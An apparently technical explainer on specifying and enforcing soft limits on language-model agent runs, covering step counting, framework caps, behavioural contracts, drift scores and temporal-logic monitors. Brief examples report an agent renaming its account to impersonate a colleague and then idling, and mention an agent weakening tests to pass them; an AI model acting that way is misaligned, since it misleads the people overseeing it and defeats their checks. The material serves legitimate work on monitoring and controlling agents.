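# Soft limits on AI agent runs: specifying, checking and enforcing them

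## Agent runs, steps and contracts

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to work on a task. The model generates a request, such as to read a file, run a command or search the web. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next request. Because the work happens in steps, the software can record them, and another program can check the record against rules.

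Some of these rules are hard limits, which a run must never breach. For example, a coding agent must not delete the production database, whatever the task. The software normally enforces a hard limit by blocking the action or ending the run. Other rules are soft limits, which a run may breach within stated bounds, and a breach leads to some response short of automatic failure. "A run should not take much longer than similar tasks usually take" is a sensible rule for an agent that fixes bugs, but it should be a soft limit because a difficult bug will sometimes need a long run, and the fix is still worth keeping. To use this limit, an engineer has to decide what a step is, what length is usual, how far past the usual is too far, and what should happen then.

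### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building kit, describes the loop that an agent runs. The model first receives the user's instruction and descriptions of the available tools. It answers with text, requests for tool calls, or both. The software executes the calls and adds their results to the model's input, and the model answers again. The loop ends when an answer contains no tool call. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the same loop for the OpenAI Agents SDK, except that an agent may also hand the task to another agent, which continues from the same history.

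A run, or trajectory, is everything from the instruction to the end. In *A Survey on AgentOps*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) write it as a sequence (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), where each a is an action and each s is the state of the system before or after an action. The model only writes requests, so it can affect the outside world only through the surrounding software. A monitor is a program outside the agent that reads the record of the run and returns a verdict, and it can therefore work without the model's cooperation.

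Anthropic illustrates the loop with the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The run goes as follows (`npm test` is the command that runs the project's tests):

| Turn | Tool calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | run `npm test` | three tests fail |
| 2 | read `auth.ts`; read `auth.test.ts` | contents of both files |
| 3 | edit `auth.ts`; run `npm test` | file changed; all three tests pass |
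| 4 | none | final message reporting the fix |

This table is a simple trace, the recorded part of a run that a monitor can read. Traces vary in what they contain. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) introduces a language for rules about agent runs. Its traces record four items for each step: the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the step's position in the run. They also include totals such as the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The step record does not include the model's reasoning.

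### What counts as a step

Five reasonable ways of counting give five lengths for the run above.

| Unit | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| Turns in which the model calls a tool | 3 |
| Model turns | 4 |
| Tool calls | 5 |
| Super-steps in LangGraph, an agent framework | 7 or 8 |
| Thoughts, actions and results, each on its own | about 14 |

The last figure assumes the model writes a line of reasoning in each of its four turns. This run would meet a limit of ten steps under four of the counts and exceed it under the fifth.

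Studies of coding agents also define the length of a run differently. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, treat a run as a list of iterations, each made of a thought, an action and a result, and measure its length in iterations. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, knew that definition but chose to count every thought, action and result as a separate step, partly to keep the detail and partly to avoid grouping neighbouring events that may be unrelated. For an agent that makes one call per turn, 30 iterations in the first study are 90 steps in the second. Both studies examined OpenHands on the same benchmark. Its average run length is 29 iterations in the first and between 61 and 80 steps in the second, depending on whether the run succeeded. The samples differ, so the difference in units does not exactly account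 for the gap. Still, a reader who compared the figures without the definitions could conclude that the agent had become far slower.

Working engineers share this confusion. On a forum for LangGraph's users, nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls but finished under a limit of 50. Another user explained that the limit applies to super-steps, which are ticks of the framework's scheduler. All the tool calls from one model turn can share a tick, so the run had used only 33 to 35. Extra code that runs before or after each model call also takes up ticks. Under a limit of 50, a plain agent gets 25 model calls, but adding one such piece of code before the model and one after it reduces that to 12, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

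A step is one model turn together with its tool calls and their results. This is the most natural unit for a monitor, because between turns the software can cleanly stop the run or add a message, and new results reach the model only then. It also matches OpenAI's *Runner*, where a turn is "one AI invocation (including any tool calls that might occur)". A step with ten parallel calls counts no more than a step with one, but this weakness matters less than using the same unit throughout. If an engineer learned a threshold by counting iterations in past runs and then applied it to a count of separate thoughts, actions and results, the alarm would go off on nearly every run.

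### Why single actions are not enough

Most runtime safeguards for agents act at the tool-call boundary, as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) observes. They inspect one proposed call at a time and allow or refuse it. This works for a ban on deleting databases but does not help with a property of the whole run.

Length is the clearest case, because inspecting a single call can't show that a run has gone on too long. The fortieth look at a file is as harmless as the first. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with four agents, two of which fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification, which is ordinary behaviour unless it happens thousands of times in a row. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and it cost $47,000.

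Order requirements work differently, because a run can break them by leaving out an action. Elkoussy and Perez compare two runs of an agent that answers questions about program code. In the first, the agent searches the code, reads a file and then answers. In the second, it gives the same answer from memory, without searching. Both runs pass a check of the final answer. Their rules require a search before the answer, a call that reads a file, and a source in some tool result for every name the answer mentions. The second run breaks all of these rules, though it contains no forbidden action. In their medical example, a triage agent that skips a required check for dangerous drug interactions or other contraindications has done its job wrongly even if the recommendation turns out fine.

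A monitor can tell whether a repeated call is useful only by checking the steps before it. The bug-fixing run above calls `npm test` twice, and the second call is useful because an edit came in between. Without the edit, it would have been a waste. Bouzenia and Pradel count a repetition only when an agent takes the same action again with the same parameters, as when it reruns a test without having changed the code. In their sample of runs by RepairAgent, a program-repair agent, repetitions made up 11.3% of consecutive pairs of actions in failed runs and 5.3% in successful ones.

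Whole-run rules also differ in when a monitor can settle them. A monitor can detect a violation of a length limit online, while the run is still going, because no later step can bring the count back down. The rule "every opened file must eventually be closed" can't be settled until the run ends, because the agent may still close the file. Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules to an offline check on the finished trace.

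### Design by contract and runtime verification

Much of the recent work writes rules about agent runs as contracts, an idea borrowed from the programming of the 1980s and 1990s. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, sought to reduce bugs in object-oriented software by building components on explicit contracts. *ET*, an introduction on the website of the Eiffel programming language, explains the idea with a telephone subscription. The client must pay the bill (the precondition), and the supplier must then provide the service (the postcondition). Each side benefits from the other's obligation, and the supplier owes nothing if the client has not paid. A contract may also contain invariants, which are conditions that hold for the component throughout its use.

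The bug-fixing run fits this form quite well. The precondition is that the user supplies a project whose tests run, and the postcondition is that they all pass at the end. A useful invariant is that `auth.test.ts` stays unchanged, since an agent could otherwise make the tests pass by weakening them. A limit on length is also an invariant, requiring that the number of steps so far never exceed N.

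What does not carry over is the kind of program Meyer had in mind. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out that design by contract assumes code that gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Agents do not behave like that, so the paper moves the enforcement of invariants out of the program and into an external control point. Ye and Tan do something similar for resources. Their contract has seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ): the permitted inputs, the required outputs, the agent's skills, the resource budgets, the time allowed, the criteria of success and the conditions for termination. Each resource i has a budget bᵢ, and consumption cᵢ(t) must satisfy cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ at every time t. Their sample budgets include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and 10 iterations. If any budget runs out before the agent has met the criteria of success, the contract enters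 the state "violated" and the run ends, so these are hard limits. (The rule for violation is cᵢ ≥ bᵢ, which overlaps with the permitted range at exactly bᵢ. Anyone who implements the scheme has to decide whether the tenth iteration is the last good one or the first bad one.)

Contracts can also cover a single model call instead of a whole run. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), they set conditions on the call's inputs, its prompt and the replies the program will accept. For example, a reply may only request a tool that the program offers. These contracts don't cover the number of steps in a run, but the paper's ranking of how firmly a program upholds a condition also applies to runs. An instruction in the prompt to take at most 20 steps ranks lowest, and a step counter in the program's code ranks higher.

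The second tradition, runtime verification, supplies the checking. A monitor checks a run's trace against a formal specification, often written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. By design, this covers only the run being monitored, whereas a proof of correctness covers every run a system could produce. Even after a thousand runs without an alarm, the next run may still loop for eleven days. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, therefore treats runtime verification as a complement to verification of the whole system, not a replacement, though it acknowledges that a proof of correctness is currently impractical for software built around a language model.

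A monitor can check only what the trace records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested formal monitors on traces from existing security benchmarks and found that the monitors' value depends as much on the contents of the trace as on the power of the specification language. A step limit needs only a count, a rule against repetition needs the arguments of every call, and a time limit needs a clock reading.

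### Fixed caps in agent frameworks

Developers already have a crude form of length limit. Ye and Tan compared eight widely used frameworks: LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Google ADK, Amazon Bedrock, LlamaIndex and smolagents. All eight have built-in iteration limits and timeouts. Seven fully support token limits, and LangGraph partially supports them. None has what Ye and Tan call an agent contract, which is unsurprising because the term is the name of their own proposal.

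Default limits on the length of a run differ widely. OpenAI's kit stops a run after 10 turns. LangGraph, according to LangChain's *Graph API*, has stopped at 10,007 super-steps since version 1.1.4, or roughly 5,000 model turns for a plain agent. Anthropic's kit has no default limit on turns or spending, although the company recommends setting a budget for agents in production. These defaults cannot all be estimates of how long a task should take, since LangGraph's guards against infinite loops and OpenAI's is a tight allowance. A developer who leaves the setting unchanged in either of those two kits gets that kind of limit without having chosen it.

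A single model call can exceed a token budget because, as Ye and Tan note, the software can count the call's tokens only after it ends. The cap can then prevent only later calls. A cap on steps avoids this problem because the software can check the count before each step begins.

The larger defect is that a fixed cap is the same for every task. By Anthropic's account, a question about which files a folder contains takes one or two turns, while restructuring a module can take dozens of tool calls. If the cap is high enough for the restructuring, an agent that gets stuck on the question can run for a very long time before it is stopped, and lowering the cap to suit the question would cut the restructuring short. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a help page for people whose runs have hit the cap, says that the usual cause is an infinite loop but that complex workflows may reach the limit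 naturally, in which case it advises raising the limit. Reaching the cap is thus weak evidence that anything went wrong, and a developer has to inspect the run to find out.

A cap also allows only two outcomes, continuing or stopping, and it stops the run without warning. With a cap of two tool-using turns, Anthropic's bug-fixing run would have ended after the agent read the files, one turn before it made the fix. LangGraph raises an error when a run reaches the cap, and nirgi complained that the partial results were lost. They can be recovered only if the developer has arranged to save the state during the run. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* describes an alternative in which the developer supplies a function that returns a prepared final message instead of the error, though the run still ends.

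At least one tool, Bernstein, adjusts the turn limit to the task. Bernstein is a program that assigns tasks to agents, and its *Explicit max_turns on task create* explains that the default turn budget depends on the complexity of the task, the speed of the model and the time allowed, with more turns for complex tasks. This budget is still a cap, and the only response to reaching it is to stop the run.

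## What makes a limit soft

A fixed cap ends the run when the agent reaches it. An engineer who wants a gentler limit must decide what happens instead, and "soft" can mean at least five things. The table applies each to a limit of 40 steps.

| Meaning | Definition | With a limit of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | A breach is acceptable if the run complies again within k steps | For k = 3, a run that breaches the limit at step 41 must comply again by step 44 |
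| Penalty | A breach costs more the larger it is | A result at step 45 is worth a little less than one at step 40, and a result at step 55 much less |
| Quota | At most a stated share of runs may breach | No more than 5 runs in 100 may go past step 40 |
| Advice | The agent knows the limit, but nothing enforces it | The agent's instructions include "Try to finish within 40 steps" |
| Duty | A breach creates a new obligation | From step 41 the agent must report why it is late, or ask for permission to go on |

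Writers can easily shift from one meaning of "soft" to another. Ye and Tan take the contrast between hard and soft constraints from real-time systems, where breaking a soft constraint leads to worse service instead of termination, which is close to a penalty. But by "soft enforcement" they mean that the software puts the remaining budget in the prompt and leaves the agent to stay within it, which is advice.

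Real-time computing deals with programs that have to respond by a deadline. A program must never miss a hard deadline, such as one in an aircraft's flight controls. With a soft deadline, as in a hotel booking system, a late answer is still useful, but less so than a prompt one. Engineers can describe both with a function that relates a result's value to its completion time. For a hard deadline, the function drops from 1 to 0 at the deadline, and for a soft one it falls gradually. The same function works for an agent if time is measured in steps instead of seconds.

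The duty meaning has a counterpart in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Philosophers call a duty that applies only after someone has broken another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, and such duties are hard to formalize. Suppose that Smith must not murder Jones, but that if he does, he must do it gently. Smith murders Jones. It seems to follow that Smith must murder Jones gently, and since nobody can murder gently without murdering, that Smith must murder Jones. A carelessly written step limit has the same flaw. Suppose that a run must not reach step 41, but that if it does, it must send a report at that step. Once the run reaches step 41, it must do something it can do only there, so it seems that the run ought to be past its limit. A monitor avoids the problem by treating the two rules separately. It records the breach, which nothing later cancels, and then checks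 for the report.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Recovery has the most developed formal theory. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, defines a contract as a tuple:

C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

P contains the preconditions and I the invariants, as in design by contract. The invariants apply to the state of the system at each step, and the governance constraints G apply to the agent's actions. Both can be hard or soft. "The output contains no personal data" is a hard invariant, and "the reply keeps a professional tone" is a soft one. The recovery mechanism R takes a broken soft constraint and the current state and returns a short list of corrective actions. R need not cover every case. When it has no action to return, the monitor reports a failed recovery and a person or a supervising program decides what to do.

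At each step t the monitor computes two scores. The hard compliance score C_hard(t) is the share of hard constraints that hold at that step, and the soft compliance score C_soft(t) is the share of soft constraints that hold. If one of ten soft constraints fails, C_soft(t) is 0.9.

Bhardwaj's central definition, (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, uses these scores. An agent satisfies the contract over a session of T steps if, provided that the preconditions hold at the start, it meets two conditions:

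- With probability at least p, C_hard(t) = 1 at every step.
- With probability at least p, every step t at which C_soft(t) < 1 − δ has a step t′ with C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ, where t′ lies between t and t + k and no later than T.

With p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the second condition means that in at least 95% of sessions, whenever more than a tenth of the soft constraints fail together, the share is back to a tenth or less within three steps. (Bhardwaj also gives a version without probabilities. It requires even the soft constraints to hold at every step, so its recovery clause never has anything to do.)

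The definition allows more violations than it appears to. The probability p applies to hard constraints too, so at p = 0.95, one session in twenty may break a rule described as absolute in the contract. Bhardwaj suggests setting p to at least 0.99 where safety is at stake. The soft condition also requires only one good step within the window, so with k = 3, an agent whose only soft constraint concerns tone could be rude in three out of four replies throughout the session and still pass. And δ is a share of the constraints, regardless of which ones fail, so with ten soft constraints and δ = 0.1, the same one can fail throughout the session.

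### What recovery buys

Bhardwaj supports the approach with a lemma. Let q be the probability that the agent complies at any one step, and r the probability that recovery succeeds after a breach. If the steps are independent, the agent complies at all T steps with probability qᵀ. With recovery, the probability that the agent repairs every breach is at least

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r).

A step causes lasting damage only if the agent breaches the limit, which has probability 1 − q, and recovery then fails, which has probability 1 − r. Summing the product of these probabilities over T steps gives an upper bound on the chance of lasting damage during the session. For q = 0.99 and 100 steps, the probability of a session without any breach is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. If recovery works 95% of the time, the probability that no breach goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95.

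Bhardwaj concludes that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay, but only the bound is linear. If the steps are independent, the exact probability of no lasting breach is (1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))ᵀ, which still decays exponentially, though more slowly than without recovery. It is 0.951 after 100 steps and 0.368 after 2,000, when the linear bound reaches zero. Recovery that works 95% of the time makes lasting breaches twenty times rarer, so the agent can run about twenty times as long at the same overall risk.

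### Are the steps independent?

The 0.366 figure assumes that steps are independent. If they aren't, the same 0.99 probability of complying at each step can produce very different shares of clean 100-step sessions. If every session contains exactly one breach, at a random step, no sessions are clean. If 1% of sessions breach at every step and the others never do, 99% are clean.

The 0.95 bound is more robust because adding up probabilities does not require independence, but it still depends on having the right value of r. In Bhardwaj's tests, recovery rates ranged from 17% to 100% depending on the model. At 17%, the bound falls from 0.95 to 0.17.

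Measured task success, which is not quite the same as compliance, is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than independence would predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long workflows in which later calls to outside services depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did them individually. If success on each segment were independent, it would complete 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a run through the whole chain doesn't have to pass every intermediate check again.

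In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33.0% expected if errors were independent. The paper attributes such shortfalls to positive correlation between errors. This seems backwards, because at a given error rate, positive correlation concentrates the errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs without any. The shortfall suggests instead that the steps of a long task are harder, even for an agent that has made no errors so far. The average over the paper's ten models doesn't show a shortfall. It fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, which is above the 34% that independence predicts (0.763⁴), though this comparison is rough because the models differ a good deal.

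Dependence probably matters most for r. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. It estimates that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulator). These estimates come from reading the runs by hand, and whether a given step was correct is often a matter of opinion. Self-conditioning could affect repairs because an agent trying to repair a breach has that breach in its context. Bhardwaj expects the opposite, that compliance becomes more likely just after a successful recovery, which would also be a form of dependence.

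Attempts to recover can also fail. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error from the system's state. The sample excludes runs that recovered and succeeded, so it can't provide a value for r.

According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), there are still few direct measurements of how steps depend on one another in deployed agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It finds evidence for an alternative pattern, in which runs either go well or derail completely. If that pattern holds, the 0.366 figure is a poor guide to any particular agent.

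Independence also matters when agents work in a chain. Bhardwaj proves that if agents A and B each satisfy their contracts, the chain satisfies a combined contract under four conditions: B accepts the type of output that A produces, A's guarantees imply B's preconditions, A's rules permit nothing that B's rules forbid, and A's recovery actions leave a state in which B can still start. The chain's probability of compliance is then at least p_A · p_B · p_h, where p_h is the probability of a sound handoff. For five agents at 0.95 and four handoffs at 0.98, this lower bound is 0.714. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that B's success doesn't depend on how A arrived at its output, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can fail when both agents use the same language model. Without the assumption, the lower bound falls to 0.67. The drop is small because the chain has only nine parts, counting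 agents and handoffs. Over a session of 100 steps, the probability of compliance could be almost anything without independence. The sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), aims to certify chains without assuming independence.

### The drift score

A compliance score registers a breach only after it has happened. To get earlier warning, Bhardwaj defines a drift score:

D(t) = w_c · D_compliance(t) + w_d · D_distributional(t)

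The weights w_c and w_d add up to 1. The first part is the weighted share of constraints that the agent is breaking at step t. The second part uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the agent's recent mix of actions with the mix in reference sessions where the agent complied. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1. If an agent that usually divides its time between searching and reading starts only searching, the second part rises, even though no rule forbids searching.

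Bhardwaj models the drift over time with the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts if nothing corrects it, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. The correction is proportional to the drift D and on average cancels new drift when α = γD, so the long-run mean is α/γ. For example, if an agent drifts by 0.01 per step and the correction has strength 0.1, its drift settles around 0.1. The long-run distribution is Gaussian with variance σ²/2γ, from which Bhardwaj derives that the probability of the drift exceeding its mean by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²).

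A Gaussian variable can take any value, but the drift score must stay between 0 and 1. Bhardwaj argues that the model will rarely produce negative scores if the standard deviation is small compared with the mean. That is true for a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02, but if the standard deviation is also 0.1, the model gives negative scores a 16% probability.

The score's upper limit causes more trouble. The paper's condition for bounded drift is γ > α, which makes the predicted mean, α/γ, less than 1. But the score never exceeds 1, so its mean can't either, with or without a contract. When γ is smaller than α, the model predicts a mean above 1, which is impossible. Meeting the condition therefore shows that the model might apply, but it doesn't show whether the agent behaves acceptably, since even a mean drift of 0.9 would meet it.

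When the score is well inside its range and there is little noise, the model reasonably describes a score that fluctuates around some level. That level is roughly α/γ, so doubling the correction strength γ halves it. This follows from the assumption that the correction is proportional to the drift. Whether a real agent settles down has to be measured, and in Bhardwaj's own twelve-turn sessions the score was still rising in the second half.

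### A step count cannot recover

Recovery makes sense for a breach that the agent can correct. An agent that wrote a curt reply can make its next one polite. If too many of its last 20 tool calls were searches, it can read files until the share of searches falls back within the limit. But an agent that exceeds a limit on its total number of steps cannot recover, because it cannot undo a step.

Let n(t) be the number of steps taken by time t. Because n(t) never falls, once it exceeds a limit of 40 it stays above 40. Bhardwaj's soft condition requires the agent to comply again within the window, which is impossible for a step limit, whatever the value of k. Recovery therefore has r = 0, and no corrective action in R can change that. Ye and Tan note in passing that the used share of a budget never decreases, because consumption is cumulative.

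If an engineer lists a step limit as a soft constraint anyway, its effect depends on how many unrelated soft constraints are in the file. With δ = 0.1 and five soft constraints in total, a run that passes step 40 has a soft score of at most 0.8 from then on. It can't meet the soft condition, so the limit is effectively hard. With ten, the score falls to 0.9, which the contract accepts, and the agent can go on for eleven days without failing the contract if it keeps the other nine rules. The breach also raises the drift score by a fixed amount for the rest of the run, and no correction can undo that increase.

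Bhardwaj's examples of soft governance constraints are token budget warnings, response latency thresholds and soft timeouts. Latency can recover because the next response may be faster, but a run's token total and elapsed time only increase.

In *Budgets*, a guide to Anthropic's hosted service for managed agents, Avilla (2026) gave a research agent a spending cap of ten cents. The session paused at twelve cents, because the service checks the cap only between model requests. Avilla then tried to lower the cap to one cent, but the service rejected this because a cap must be above the amount already spent. After Avilla raised the cap to five dollars, the agent resumed and finished at $1.83. This differs from recovery as Bhardwaj defines it, in which the agent changes its behaviour and the constraint stays fixed, because here the owner raised the limit and the agent kept spending.

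Bad bookkeeping can also make a usage count seem to fall. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a countdown of the tokens left for a task. If a developer condenses the conversation partway through and doesn't pass on the remaining amount, the countdown restarts from the full total, even though the agent has already used some of those tokens.

An engineer who wants recovery can instead limit a quantity that can fall, such as the average number of steps per finished subtask. An agent that has finished two subtasks in 30 steps averages 15, and if it finishes a third in three more steps, the average drops to 11. This limits the agent's pace but does not replace a limit on length, because an agent that keeps inventing easy subtasks can stay under it indefinitely. Whether a limit on repetition allows recovery depends on what it counts. The number of identical calls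 in a row resets at the next different call, but the total number of repeated calls, like a step count, never falls.

### Terms that fit a step limit

The other four meanings of "soft" apply to a quantity that only grows. Each leads to a different contract term, and a monitor can determine at different times whether each term has been met or broken.

| Meaning | Contract term | When a monitor can settle it |
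|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A correct result is worth 1 up to step 40 and loses 0.05 for every further step, reaching 0 at step 60 | At the end of the run |
| Quota | Of every 200 runs on tasks of this kind, at most 10 may go past step 40 | At the eleventh such run, or after all 200 |
| Advice | Before each step, the software tells the agent how many of its 40 steps are left | Before each step |
| Duty | A run that has not finished after 40 steps pauses, and a named person decides whether to end it or to grant a stated number of further steps | After step 40 |

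The penalty is the natural choice for comparing finished runs, for example when a team has to choose between a fast agent and a slower one that succeeds more often. It is less helpful during a run. At step 50 a correct result would still be worth 0.5, but nobody knows yet whether the agent will produce one, and the penalty alone is not enough to decide whether the software should let it continue.

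A quota limits the share of runs that may exceed the step limit, so one long run does not breach it, and a run of 4,000 steps counts the same as a run of 41. Checking a quota takes many sessions. Bhardwaj calculates that a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needs about 160 sessions on average to tell a compliance rate of 95% from one of 90%, with a 5% risk of error either way. For a step limit, that means telling a team that exceeds the limit in 5% of its runs from one that exceeds it in 10%. The allowed share should be chosen using data on past runs.

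The term for advice binds only the software. A monitor can check that the agent received the countdown, but an agent that ignores the countdown breaks no rule. Anthropic calls its token budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and recommends combining it with a separate parameter, `max_tokens`, which cuts off each response at a fixed length. Advice may well shorten runs, but advice alone is not a limit that a monitor can enforce.

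The remaining meaning, duty, is the only one that settles what should happen to a particular run after step 40. It is also the closest to Anthropic's spending cap. Avilla describes reaching the cap as "a pause, not a failure": the files and the conversation stay intact, and the service can notify a supervising program, which decides whether to raise the cap. The agent can't get past the cap on its own. A lighter duty can apply earlier, such as the warning Ye and Tan suggest when the agent has used more than 80% of a budget, which for 40 steps means at step 33.

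A duty needs a hard limit above it. If the person can grant 20 more steps every time the run pauses, and approves each request out of habit, the run has no upper bound. A second term could set one by ending any run that reaches, say, step 200. The duty also takes somebody's attention, so the soft limit should be high enough that ordinary runs don't reach it.

### Step 41 and step 39

Suppose an agent fixes a bug correctly and finishes at step 41. Under a hard cap of 40, the user would pay for 40 steps and get nothing. The run also fails under the recovery definition, because its only breach comes at the last step and the recovery window closes when the session ends. It gets the same verdict as a run that looped for a week. The penalty term values the fix at 0.95, and the quota counts the run as one of the ten permitted long runs. Both results seem about right. The duty term does less well,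 because it pauses the run one step before the end, and if the named person has gone home, the fix doesn't arrive until morning. For a small overrun, a duty to report without stopping is better. The contract could require a report at step 41 and a pause only at step 60.

The opposite case is a run that has reached step 39 and is plainly making no progress. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. In the last 81 of its 98 actions, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. If each action is one step, then at step 39 the agent had been waiting for 22 steps and still complied with a limit of 40 under all five meanings.

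Lowering the limit to 25 would catch this run sooner, but it would also catch every sound run that needs between 26 and 40 steps. The waiting agent's problem was lack of progress, which calls for a separate rule, such as "no more than eight steps in a row without new information or a change to a file". The agent would have breached this rule at about step 26. Unlike the step limit, this rule can be soft in Bhardwaj's sense, because the count of idle steps would have reset to zero as soon as a reply arrived.

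## Writing a limit so that a machine can check it

A person can apply the rule "a run that has not finished after 40 steps must report why" as it stands, but a program can check it only if it is written in a form that gives exactly one answer for every possible trace. Most work on verifying agents uses temporal logic for this, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026).

### Temporal logic on finite traces

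The atoms of a temporal logic formula are basic statements that are true or false at a single step. For a coding agent, the atom "edit" could mean that the agent edits a file at this step, and "test" could mean that it runs the tests. Logical connectives combine atoms within a step: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Four temporal operators relate a step to the steps after it.

| Operator | Reading | True at a step if |
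|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p is true at this step and at every later one |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at this step or at some later one |
| X p | next p | there is a next step, and p is true at it |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at this step or a later one, and p is true at every step before that |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. The formula G(edit → F test) means that whenever the agent edits a file, it runs the tests in the same step or later. The run that fixed `auth.ts` satisfies this formula because the agent made its edit and ran the tests in one turn.

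"Until" is useful for rules about order, but it is stricter than the English word. The formula ¬refund U check means that the agent gives no refund before it checks the policy, and that the check eventually happens. An agent that did neither would break the rule. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo therefore write the rule as (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund, which also accepts runs without any refund.

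The original form of the logic describes infinite traces. Agent runs end, so monitors use a variant for finite traces, LTLf. The main difference is that at the last step X p is false whatever p is, because there is no next step. As *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) notes, the formula ¬X true therefore holds only at the end of a trace. People writing rules can overlook this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives the example G(tool_call → X verify_output), which requires the agent to verify each tool call's output at the next step. If verifying is itself a tool call, each verification needs another one after it, so no finite run that uses a tool can satisfy the rule.

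### From a formula to an automaton

A monitor can use an automaton to avoid evaluating the formula on the whole trace again after every step. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and combination of atom values. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) states that a trace satisfies the formula exactly when it leaves the automaton in an accepting state. The monitor needs to store only the current state between steps, so the computation per step does not grow with the length of the trace.

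The automaton for G(edit → F test) needs two states. It starts in "clear", which is accepting. An edit without a test in the same step moves it to "pending", which is not accepting, and the next test moves it back. A run that ends in "pending" has broken the rule.

In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's monitor, ContrAgent, avoids constructing the whole automaton by keeping the part of the formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy and rewriting it after each event.

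### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

During a run, a checker needs more verdicts than "satisfied" and "violated", because later steps may change the answer. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) uses four verdicts, which combine the answer for the trace so far with whether any continuation could change it. The rule F test is currently violated until the agent runs the tests, then permanently satisfied. The rule G ¬delete is currently satisfied until the agent deletes something, then permanently violated.

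A monitor can read the verdict from the automaton's current state. An accepting state means "satisfied", and that verdict is permanent if no path leads from there to a non-accepting state. Likewise, a non-accepting state means "violated", and that verdict is permanent if no path leads to an accepting state. Once a verdict is permanent, the monitor can stop checking that rule. The end of the run also makes every verdict final, as *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) points out. Some rules, such as G(edit → F test), never get a permanent verdict before then, because a new edit can always change the verdict to "violated" and a new test can always change it back.

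*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Agent-C, that detects permanent violations without an automaton. Agent-C translates rules such as "authenticate the user before reading an order" into first-order logic. Before each tool call, it uses a solver to check whether the trace, with that call added, could still be continued in a way that complies with the rules. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy also rose by about four percentage points for each model.

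### Keeping the count outside the automaton

Temporal logic can express a fixed step limit without numbers. The formula ¬XX…X true, with forty Xs, means there is no forty-first step. Its automaton has 42 states, one for each count from 0 to 40 and one for runs that have exceeded the limit. A limit of 100,000 tokens would need about 100,000 states, and each new limit would need a new automaton.

ContrAgent does the counting outside the automaton. At each event, the monitor updates a set of counters, compares them with their bounds and passes only the results, true or false, to the automaton. For instance, the predicate Cnt(T) ≤ N is true as long as the agent has called tool T at most N times. The rule "at most two transfers" becomes G(Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2), whose automaton needs only two states, however large the bound is. ContrAgent also counts tokens and consecutive calls to the same tool,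 so limits on tokens and some limits on repetition have the same form.

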